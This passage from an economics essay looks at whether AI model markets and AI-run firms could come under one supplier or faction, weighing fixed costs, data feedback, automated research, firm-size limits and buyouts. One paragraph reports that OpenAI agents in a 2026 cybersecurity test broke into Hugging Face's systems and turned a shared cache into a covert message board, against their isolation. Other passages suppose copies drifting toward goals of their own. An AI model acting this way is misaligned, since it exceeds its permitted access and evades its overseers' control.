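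Only one run lasted 26 weeks and only four lasted 12, so very few runs support the trend. Both models were small for 2026, with about 27 billion and 20 billion parameters. Replacing the larger model with the smaller one raised the Gini coefficient by 6 percent and cut median wealth by 23 percent, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on either measure. Owners almost never changed a price, partly because of how the researchers set up the menus. More capable agents that could issue shares, make loans and buy each other's businesses might produce a very different distribution of wealth.

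## Whether the market for AI models tends toward one supplier

Capital usually takes decades to concentrate through luck and patience, but it can concentrate within a few years in a market with high fixed costs. The market for AI models is one example, because models cost a great deal to train but little to copy. If one company sold nearly all the models that other businesses run on, it might earn enough to buy much else. A single supplier wouldn't necessarily mean a single power, though, because its customers could still be many factions with different owners and goals.

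### What a model costs

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and other data, has a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use such as answering medical questions, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference, or running the finished model, costs little per answer. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

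AI models also have economies of scope. One model can serve many trades, so one company can serve several trades more cheaply than several specialists can. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion and fine-tuning costs $20 million per trade. One company serving ten trades spends $1.2 billion, while ten specialists that each train their own model spend $10.2 billion in total. A specialist avoids most of its cost if it can fine-tune a model someone else has trained.

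### Whether costs or sales grow faster

Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost of staying at the frontier is rising so fast that a market of any given size supports fewer and fewer companies, which pushes it toward natural monopoly. But better models also attract more spending, and they say it is unclear whether costs or spending will grow faster.

A standard economic model shows how the two growth rates affect the number of companies. Suppose N equal companies sell identical AI models and each decides how much to supply. Under simple assumptions about demand, each company keeps 1/N² of customers' total spending after paying its running costs. If customers spend $100 billion a year, ten companies keep $1 billion each, and four keep $6.25 billion each. The market can therefore support ten companies if each must spend $1 billion a year on training, but only four if each must spend $6.25 billion.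 If training costs tripled every year while customers' spending doubled, a market with room for ten companies would have room for only three after five years.

So far, sales seem to have kept up with spending on computing power. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that this spending had been growing about threefold a year for leading models. They put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion in the year to June 2026. Together, the two estimates imply that sales grew about fourfold a year, but the comparison is rough because the analysts may not have counted the same things.

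Growth that fast can't last. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to raise their spending on AI by about 50 percent, from $1,358 per employee in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026. That figure covers all kinds of AI investment, not only models. But if growth in spending on models slowed to that rate while training costs kept tripling, the number of companies the market could support would halve every two years.

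### Why high costs can leave a few companies

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. A sunk cost is money a company can't recover by leaving the industry. In some industries, technology sets this cost, as when every producer needs a plant of a certain size. A larger market then has room for more producers. In other industries, companies choose how much to spend on improving their product's appeal, through means such as research or advertising. A larger market increases the reward for having a better product, so the existing companies spend more and newcomers find it no easier to enter.

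AI is one of the industries in which companies choose how large their sunk costs are. A company can make a language model without spending $1 billion, but to match the best models it has to spend roughly what their makers spend.

In the simplest version of Sutton's model, the number of companies N satisfies N + 1/N = 2 + β/2, where β is the percentage increase in development costs needed to make the product 1 percent better. If β is 4, there is room for three companies, and if β is 10, for six. The size of the market doesn't appear in the equation because a market ten times as large leads each company to spend ten times as much. When costs rise steeply with quality, more companies stay in business because pulling ahead is expensive. The number falls below two only if β is less than 1, which means quality is very cheap to improve.

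Nobody has measured β for AI models, partly because quality here means how much customers would pay, which benchmarks don't measure. The equation also assumes that companies start equal and that today's lead doesn't make tomorrow's research cheaper. Sutton's theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, so it shows how an AI oligopoly could last but can't rule out a monopoly.

### How a small lead could grow

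Economists say a market tips when a small lead grows by itself until one company has nearly all the sales. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, such as search engines and social networks. In many of those markets, one company started, many others imitated it, and years of losses followed. When investors stopped funding the losses, one or a few platforms survived and earned monopoly profits. Today's fierce competition in AI could therefore be an early stage of monopoly.

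Economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia helped tip platform markets toward one supplier. Scale and scope matter about as much for AI models, but network effects matter much less. A social network is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, while a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.

Data feedback loops can help either the leading company or one that is behind. A popular model collects more conversations, which its maker can use to improve it, but Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such loops can help the company that is behind if each extra piece of data improves a model much less than the one before. A company going from one million useful conversations to two million may then improve its model more than one going from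 50 million to 60 million.

Some people think inertia protects the leader in AI as it does on platforms. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence. It examines Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models. In any given month, more than half of firms used only one model. The share using several rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave one model over 90 percent of their business.

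Because of inertia, a new leader also wins customers more slowly. Suppose 2 percent of the customers of other companies reconsider their supplier each week, and all of them pick whichever company has the best model. A company that leads for seven weeks takes 13 percent of its rivals' customers, and one that leads for a year takes 65 percent. Customers would move faster with software that sends each request to the most suitable model, and Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expects such software to make switching easier.

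### Train once, run many copies

The research organisation Epoch AI gives a different argument for increasing returns, based on computer chips. A company can use more chips both to run more copies of its model and to train a better model, so that each copy gets more done.

To estimate the combined effect of training and inference, suppose that doubling a company's inference computation (I) doubles its output, and that multiplying its training computation (T) by ten lets it divide its inference computation by 10^c without changing its output. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, a company that doubles both training and inference computation produces four times as much.

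A company with 60 percent of all chips would then produce 69 percent of the output, and its only rival would produce 31 percent. Two companies with half the chips each would together produce half as much as one company with all of them. Returns like these would make AI a natural monopoly if they held at every scale, though Epoch AI draws no conclusion about how many companies will survive.

Epoch AI doesn't expect economies of scale to continue indefinitely. The trade-off between training and inference works only within a limited range, and for any task there is probably a point beyond which further training brings no meaningful improvement. A small company that has reached this point is as efficient at the task as a much larger one. Demirer and colleagues found that developers already use fairly weak models for translation and role-play, while programmers prefer models near the frontier.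 The advantage of size should therefore last longer in programming than in translation.

Epoch AI also assumes stable prices. Prices would fall if output grew fourfold, but this wouldn't protect a small company selling the same work, because it would have to accept the lower price too. The small company's best protection is access to a model it didn't have to train. If it can download one as good as the leader's, the size of the leader's training budget no longer matters.

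### A data loop with a threshold

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models the data feedback loop with four competing companies. Customers prefer better and cheaper models but have varied tastes, so the best model wins more sales but not all of them. Each sale gives the company data for improving its model, and the data goes out of date. The outcome depends on the ratio between how efficiently companies turn usage into useful data and how fast that data loses value.

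In their simulation, one company starts with 10 percent more data than the others. If the ratio is below about 1.5, its lead fades and the four companies end with equal shares, but above that the lead grows until one company has nearly the whole market. Breaking up the monopolist wouldn't help for long, because one of the pieces would soon dominate again. Zhang and Zhang would instead make the leader share its data.

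The simulation doesn't show which side of the threshold the real industry is on. Zhang and Zhang set the ratio at 1.2 in their main scenario because that is below the threshold, not because anyone measured it. When they tested the model by varying this and other settings by up to 20 percent, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.44, so it never reached the threshold of 1.5. Their formula for the threshold doesn't confirm that figure. With the main scenario's settings, and once the stock of data stops changing, the formula implies that a market of four equal companies is unstable whatever the ratio.

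In another experiment, which may matter more in practice, one company permanently raised its research effort by 50 percent while the other three kept theirs the same. Within five years it had nearly the whole market. The rivals would have needed to spend about 1.7 times as much as before to keep their shares. Four companies can therefore coexist in this model only if they all keep investing at similar rates. Real companies respond when a rival spends more, if they can borrow the money.

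### Leaders since 2023

The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sold products built on the same models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7 percent. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

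The lead in both capability and sales has kept changing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, had 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of sales on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models there at the end of that year had existed ten months earlier.

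Customers in general probably switch less readily than OpenRouter's users do. Those users are mostly developers, many of them at start-ups, who chose a service designed to make switching easy. About half of their recent usage was programming. A hospital that has built its records system around one model can't change supplier as quickly.

Companies have found it much easier to enter the bottom of the market than the top. The number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models. The number with closed models stayed at ten from April onward. Several start-ups had dropped out in 2024, when larger companies hired away their leaders. By April 2026, Besanson counted three major suppliers of models to businesses: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sutton's theory would predict roughly this pattern of a few large companies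 and many small ones.

### Prices, revenue and losses

Prices don't look like those of a monopoly. The price of performance that only the best models offered in 2023 has since fallen about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues. Customers still pay about the same average price per token because they have moved to better models. Makers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch and tend to charge a similar price for its successor.

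It's unclear whether a leader could win the market by cutting prices. *State of AI* (2026), which also used OpenRouter's data, compared different models and found that those priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Cheap models are often worse, which may hide some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model and found that a 10 percent price cut increased usage by slightly more than 10 percent.

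Revenue has also moved between companies. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) collected revenue announcements from the two largest start-ups. OpenAI reported sales of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year. Anthropic, which was too small to be listed separately in the 2023 market shares, reported annualized sales of more than $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. None of these figures is audited annual revenue, and the companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was less certain than its growth.

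Both companies were spending heavily to compete. Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more from 2026 to 2030 than it took in. These losses fit the platform story, in which companies lose money for years hoping to be the one that survives.

Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about ten years, and it will owe about 80 percent of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. That averages about $52 billion a year, slightly more than its annualized sales in May. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contract. If sales fell short, these obligations could ruin the company. But they give it a reason to keep selling through a price war, since it would still owe most of the money if it left the market.

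Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson calculates that to justify those prices, the companies would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years, or $733 billion if investors accept a lower return and the companies keep more of each dollar of revenue. The similar valuations could mean that investors expect both companies to survive, or that they expect one to become a monopoly worth about $1.8 trillion and think each is equally likely to do so.

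### Open-weight models as a limit on the leader

The company with the best closed model can't charge much more for it than its advantage over the best free model is worth. In November 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was 73 points behind the leader in a ranking based on users' votes. By Korinek and Vipra's formula for converting points into odds, users would have preferred the leading model's answer about 60 percent of the time.

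Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete on price. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosting companies in December 2025, up from 27 in late 2024, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores.

Even so, open models consistently made up less than 30 percent of usage on OpenRouter, and their share fell after August 2025. Customers paid about ten times as much for closed models that scored no better on tests. The tests probably miss qualities customers care about, such as reliability, so open models limit a leader's prices less than the scores suggest.

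The supply of open models also depends on companies that have a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models didn't undercut its main business. It had also started late, and its first Llama model was too weak to sell against the leaders. A company that took the lead would have less reason to give its models away. Open models could therefore become scarce when customers need them most, after the companies that are behind give up.

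### Whether automated research would make a lead last

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that platforms didn't have, in which better AI helps to build better AI. They think it could give the leader a large monopoly if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

Suppose two laboratories have equal resources, but one starts with AI tools that are 20 percent better, and research speed depends on tool quality. The table shows the better laboratory's lead once the other's tools are 25 times as good as at the start.

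| Effect of tools twice as good on research speed | Leader's advantage in quality |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 4% |
| 2 times as fast | 20% |
| 2.8 times as fast | 214% |

As with Davidson's two economies, the second laboratory stays the same number of weeks behind in all three cases. Automated research therefore doesn't lengthen a lead by itself, but it can make each week of the lead worth more.

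The leader can lengthen its lead only by gaining something its rival lacks, most likely chips. If it used its profits to get twice as many chips as its rival, and research speed rose in proportion, progress that took the leader 20 weeks would take the rival 40, and a seven-week lead would grow to 27 weeks. Long contracts make this hard to do quickly. Anthropic's commitments may be a burden if sales fall, but they also reserve computing power that a rival with a seven-week lead can't buy.

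The leader could also keep its best tools from rival researchers, much as Kokotajlo expected a leader to keep its best machines. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public but limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. Besanson argues that restricting a top model gives its owner a longer-lasting advantage than offering rivals slower service, because competition among the public models doesn't erode it. His calculations assume a single supplier, so they show what that company would gain but not how it would become the only one.

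Google said in 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, and the lead on Epoch AI's index kept changing for more than a year and a half afterward. This is only weak evidence that using AI for research won't lock in one company's lead, because writing code is only part of research. If AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results, a laboratory's research speed might depend much more on the quality of its own models. I think this is the most plausible way for the market to tip toward one supplier, since network effects are weak and nobody has shown that user data is decisive. It would also give a company the kind of lead it would need to outgrow the rest of the world.

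### What would show that the market had tipped

A large market share isn't enough to show that the market tends toward one supplier. In 2023, OpenAI had the best model and, with Microsoft, more than two-thirds of spending, yet rivals caught up within about a year. Stronger evidence would be one company staying ahead for longer than its rivals needed to train a new model, with each of its releases taking them longer to match than the one before.

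Prices and investment would provide further evidence that the market was moving toward one supplier. A company that could raise its prices well above its costs without losing customers would no longer face the competition that has kept prices falling. Rivals might cancel training runs because they could no longer raise the money. Fewer companies would make closed models, and fewer of those trailing the leader would release open ones.

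The chip market was already far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of sales of graphics processors for data centres in early 2024. They warn that a dominant supplier of chips or cloud computing could merge with a model maker and stop supplying that company's rivals. A model maker with ordinary technology might then win the market because nobody else could get enough chips.

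Public market data might not reveal the most important case, in which a laboratory keeps its best model for its own research and sells older ones. The market could still look competitive, with low prices and frequent changes of leader. An outside inspector could detect this only by testing unreleased models and finding out how much computing power each laboratory uses for its own research.

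## Whether AI-run firms stop growing at some size

A laboratory with the best AI could run hospitals, mines and banks itself instead of selling its models to them. If it became more efficient with every business it added, it might keep adding them until it ran nearly everything. Human firms stop growing long before that point. How large an AI-run firm would grow depends on why human firms stop and which of those reasons apply to AI workers.

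### Why human firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on a market. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm avoids those costs by giving orders to employees, but managing them also costs money, and more so as the firm takes on more activities. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

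Suppose every outside purchase costs $15 in searching and negotiating. The first activity a firm runs itself costs $1 to manage, the second $2, the third $3, and so on. The firm will run 15 activities and buy everything else.

Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that management gets harder as a firm grows because orders and reports lose something each time they pass through a layer of managers. If 90 percent of what the chief executive intends survives each layer, only 53 percent survives six layers. If each manager has ten subordinates, growing tenfold adds one layer, so a firm ten times as large needs an 11 percent gain in productivity from its size to offset the loss from the extra layer.

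Friedrich Hayek's explanation is that a central planner can't collect all the knowledge it needs quickly enough. He made this argument in 1945 against economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. Much of the knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which truck is about to make a journey half empty. Prices convey some of it without a planner. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of users cut back without knowing why.

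Large firms have Hayek's problem too. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper about software companies, points out that the knowledge behind a decision is spread across specialists and often stays with them. Some of it, such as the ethical side of a technical choice, has no price or similar signal to carry it to the people in charge.

### Larger firms, but not one firm

These limits have moved as technology improved. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann studied about a century of data on US corporations and found that concentration has risen over the long run. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites them for evidence that concentration rises along with spending on research and information technology. In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today.

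Technology also moved decisions to headquarters in retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

But concentration can rise a long way without leaving only one firm. The top 1 percent of a million corporations is still 10,000 firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the ten largest US companies make up about 38 percent of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. If those ten were equal in size, they would add only 144 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which reaches 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market.

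One reason AI-run firms might stop growing is that the technology that helps a firm manage more can also make outsiders easier to deal with. By 1991, Walmart was sharing live sales data with its suppliers. It could manage more stores than before, but it could also order from separate manufacturers more easily, and it kept buying from them.

Law has also kept firms from merging. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that AI will remove most limits on firm size. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said monopolies often want to merge today but the law stops them. Dai thought the law might not cover monopolies in different industries, since merging them doesn't reduce competition in either industry. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply, but he wanted to ask a lawyer.

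They also disagreed about whether such laws would last. Dai expected competition between countries to erode them. Shah replied that inefficient countries don't disappear the way inefficient firms do, so nothing automatically removes their laws. A government would have to understand the case for giant firms and trust it enough to act. Dai answered that ordinary politics would do much to move governments toward allowing such firms, because authoritarian governments already lean toward central control, some other countries have weak laws against it, and leaders everywhere want power and prestige abroad.

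### What copies of one AI would change

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive. The copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central AI would then absorb what they had learned and send out new copies. Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives only a 25 percent chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

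Copying would weaken Williamson's limit. Copies could share their complete working notes instead of summaries, and none would distort its reports to protect its career. If each layer of management preserved 99 percent of the chief executive's intent, a firm would need 63 layers to lose as much of it as a human firm loses in six. Growing tenfold would then be profitable whenever it raised productivity by slightly more than 1 percent.

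It would also remove a limit that Patel takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen asks why no excellent company has cloned itself and taken over every market. He answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, and that a company may not even stay the same as it ages. A successful AI firm could copy its whole staff into a new industry. The many firms that grew large and then stopped are therefore weaker evidence about AI firms than they first appear.

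The effect on Coase's limit is less clear, because AI could make both managing and buying cheaper. In the earlier example, a 90 percent cut in management costs would let the firm run 150 activities instead of 15. If AI also cut the cost of outside purchases by 90 percent, the firm would go back to running 15.

The conflict of interest between managers and shareholders could get worse in AI-run firms. Patel notes that AI managers would know almost everything about the company, while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Shareholders who couldn't check what the managers were doing might refuse to give them more capital. A faction of AIs without human owners wouldn't have this problem when investing its own money, but it would when raising money from others.

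### Moving knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask when it pays for headquarters to own everything. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, and they put in more when they expect a larger share of the proceeds. A manager who owns the café works harder because they have something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail. But headquarters can get more out of the cafés by running them together.

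Let λ be the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of extra effort. Let α be the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that a manager could still get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could get a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is certain to produce more when running the cafés together makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

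This assumes headquarters knows what the managers know. If only the manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes, the café is useless to headquarters without that manager, and local ownership works better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson warned in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that such a shift could concentrate power, because people have a say in how a business uses their knowledge when nobody else can own it.

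Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. If it can follow only K of N units, the condition for a large number of units becomes roughly λ > (N/K)(1 + α). For example, if headquarters can follow 1,000 units, λ is 1.8 and α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better up to about 1,500 units. Doubling headquarters' capacity doubles that number, so AI raises this limit but does not remove it.

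For a firm staffed by copies with one goal, the case for local ownership is even weaker than in the model. Copies that cared only about the firm's success would work equally hard whoever owned the café. The case for joint ownership would then depend on how much the units gain from joint control. Two cafés in one chain can share suppliers and recipes, but a café and a copper mine have little to coordinate, so λ for that pair is close to 1. The model therefore predicts larger firms in industries whose parts depend on each other, but it gives no reason for one firm to own every industry.

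The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, the manual already covers most of what local owners need to do, while headquarters has the marketing and supply-chain skills. A restaurant owner with a good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. He also points to Shopify, which gives small sellers the tools of a large company and leaves the business decisions to them.

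Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move from the center to the units, but they expect central control to win where units depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb's argument holds only if small owners can get good AI, which he says is more likely if several models compete. A restaurant owner loses little by staying independent if she can buy the same AI as a chain, but she may have to join the chain if she can't.

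### How good coordination would have to be

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates the skill of workers from their ability to work together. More skilled workers raise output at every size of firm. Better coordination raises the size at which output per worker peaks. In the paper's illustrative example, a firm's best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c is the workers' coordination score. The table applies the paper's formulas to several scores.

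| Coordination score | Best number of workers | Output per worker, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 2.1 |

At a score of 1, the best firm size becomes infinite, and above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". Such AI leads to one giant firm if the market is large enough to absorb all of that firm's output. In a small market, demand runs out before the firm can benefit much from its size, and firms employing humans can survive beside it.

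Under the formulas, size may also matter little near the threshold. At a score of 0.999, a firm with 174 workers produces less per worker than a firm ten times as large, but the gap is under 1 percent. At 1.01, growing tenfold raises output per worker by only about 2 percent. A firm with 60 percent of the workers would then be about 0.4 percent more productive than a firm with the other 40 percent, which a little bad luck or bad management could cancel. At 1.1, the gap between the same two firms is about 4 percent, which would be much harder for the smaller firm to survive.

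The model is a poor guide to who gets rich for two reasons. Its firms only break even, because new ones enter whenever there is a profit to make, so even the giant earns nothing extra for its owners. The model also measures size in workers. Imas and colleagues expect that as AI becomes still more skilled, the giant will need fewer agents to supply its market and will shrink by that measure, although its share of sales might not fall.

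### How well groups of agents work together

Present systems seem to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language models failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of lost context, conflicting behaviour and poor checking. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on tasks that required sequential planning. Models have improved a lot since then, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. He said agents in training easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the job.

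In July 2026, agents coordinated on a larger scale, though not for their owner. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a shared software cache and turned it into a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages there, partly because of a false belief about how the test would score them.

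About 58 percent of the agents took part, so access to a common board didn't get all of them to join one effort. The count doesn't show why the other 500 stayed out. They may have disagreed, been busy, or never read the relevant messages.

For a giant firm, the agents' independence from their owner matters more than the missing 500. Dai's argument depends on workers sharing the chief executive's goals. Copies that cooperate well with each other but not with the chief executive would be harder to manage than quarrelling humans, because a manager of humans can usually find someone willing to report the others.

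### Computation, shared errors and drift

Even loyal copies would have to use computing power to coordinate. A headquarters that examined how each pair of its units affected each other would examine about 500,000 pairs if it had 1,000 units, and about 50 million if it had 10,000. If this work cost 1 percent of revenue in the smaller firm, it would cost about 10 percent in the larger one, and a firm with 100,000 units would spend all its revenue on it. In practice, a firm would ignore most pairs, such as a café and a copper mine, because they rarely affect each other, but it would lose any gain from coordinating them.

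Shah described something similar at large companies he knew from his own work. The company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though he didn't disagree with its aims, and perfectly loyal workers might have the same trouble. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Robin Hanson had told him that people with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai asked what else makes coordination difficult and received no answer.

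Distance also limits central decision-making. Signals between Earth and Mars take minutes, so, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note, machines on Mars must act on their own. One faction could still own both planets, because a copy can make its own decisions on Mars while pursuing the goals of the faction that sent it.

Copies may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose every manager has a 5 percent chance each year of an error that destroys 90 percent of the capital in its care. A hundred equal divisions with independent managers would lose about 4.5 percent of their combined capital in an average year. If copies of one AI ran all hundred and always erred together, the average loss would be the same, but the firm would have a 5 percent chance each year of losing 90 percent of all its capital. Over many years, that does as much damage as losing about 11 percent every year. A large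 firm run by copies would therefore lose much of the safety that large firms usually get from owning many businesses.

Employing different models would reduce this risk and could also bring in different talents. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A team's weaker skill holds it back, so a team of only coders has an overall competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each has 5. But a firm that mixes models must ensure they all share its goals, and it may lose the easy communication that copies have.

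The copies might not stay identical either. If each had a 1 percent chance every month of picking up a goal of its own, about 11 percent would have done so after a year. Carl Shulman's remedy is to replace workers often with fresh copies, which loses what the old ones learned on the job. Patel's central AI would keep that knowledge by merging it back into itself, but merging could also spread one copy's altered goal to every later copy. A firm would have to inspect what it merged, and this work would grow with the number of copies.

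### Prices as a check on mistakes

A firm can find out whether one of its divisions is wasteful by comparing the division's costs with outside prices. For example, the division might make a chip for $50 when an outside supplier sells the same chip for $40. A firm that had bought every chipmaker could no longer make this comparison. The economist Ludwig von Mises made the same point about socialism in 1920. He argued that if nobody trades machines and factories, they have no real market prices, so a planner can't tell whether it is using them well.

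Patel doubts that one firm will inevitably take over the economy. Following Branwen, he argues that planning inside a firm can be faster and more efficient than a market, but that the firm's idea of success can drift away from what customers want. Profits and losses correct this drift slowly, and the firm relies more on its own judgement as it grows.

Shah and Dai argued over whether a giant firm could recreate this check internally. Dai said that separate accounts for each division would let the chief executive close any that lost more than it contributed to the rest. Shah answered that each division might become the only producer in its field, so the chief executive could see that a division was doing badly but would have nobody to replace it with. Shah wasn't sure this would happen, and he guessed that the loss from having no outside competition would be small.

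A giant firm could also set up two divisions in each field and give more capital to the better one. But if copies of one AI ran both divisions, they might overlook a method that a different AI would have tried, and the firm would never learn what it had missed.

I think the lack of outside prices would limit a firm's growth, but too late to prevent consolidation. A faction with 80 percent of the world's capital could still compare its costs with those of the firms holding the other 20 percent, and it might leave a few of them independent for that purpose. The limit gives a faction a reason not to buy its last competitors, but by then it may already be far larger than all of them combined.

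### A simulated job market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested how an AI's ability to do several jobs at once affects concentration. They simulated a market resembling a freelancing website. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients choose by price and reputation, and good work improves an agent's reputation for that kind of job.

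A human freelancer with an excellent reputation can accept only so much work, which leaves the rest for others. When Chiu and colleagues let agents take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a much larger share. With only one kind of skill in the market, a single agent could dominate it. Chiu and colleagues compare this with the winner-take-all results in CompeteAI, a 2023 simulation by Zhao and colleagues in which language models ran competing restaurants.

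Income was spread more evenly when there were more kinds of work. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one skill to 0.24 with 64, because agents could build separate reputations in different niches. The 100 agents in this experiment acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than from differences in strategy. Under those rules, past success helps an agent win the next job.

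Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with eight language models and two simple fixed strategies. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15 percent of the market, mainly by bidding low, and GPT-5 won 14.2 percent. The set-up guaranteed some of this competition, because each round offered 16 jobs and no agent could take more than three, or about 19 percent. A test without that cap would better show whether capable agents leave market share for each other.

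The market's rules also affected how much agents invested in training. Agents undercut each other and trained less when Chiu and colleagues revealed the winning bids from each round, but trained more when pay depended on the quality of the work. Concentration could therefore depend partly on who runs the marketplace, since a faction that owned it could choose rules that favoured its own agents.

The Gini coefficient that fell from 0.70 to 0.24 also counts every agent as a separate competitor. A human specialist who dominates one trade usually can't enter 63 others, but a faction could run a different specialist in each. If one faction owned all the leading specialists, it would receive nearly all the income, but the coefficient measured across agents would stay the same.

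## Whether one faction could buy out all the others

A faction that can't outgrow its rivals might try to buy them, which could concentrate ownership through a few deals rather than over decades of growth. A monopoly usually earns more than competing firms earn combined, so a buyer could in principle pay every rival more than its business is worth today and still profit. The economist John McGee wrote in 1958 that anyone could monopolise an industry this way unless the law prevented it. Mackay (1984) disagrees in *Mergers for Monopoly*, arguing that such purchases often fail even when they are legal and no newcomer can enter the industry, because an owner who expects the others to sell has a good reason not to sell.

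### The price of the last rival

*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) models firms that can buy one another before they compete. A small example shows the problem such buyers face. Firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus total output. A monopolist earns the most by producing 1/2, which sells at a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. Two competing firms each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9 (about 0.111), while three each produce 1/4 and earn 1/16 (about 0.063).

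If there are two firms, the rival earns 1/9 by refusing to sell, so the buyer has to pay 1/9. The buyer then earns 1/4 as a monopolist and keeps 0.139 after the payment, more than the 0.111 it earned before.

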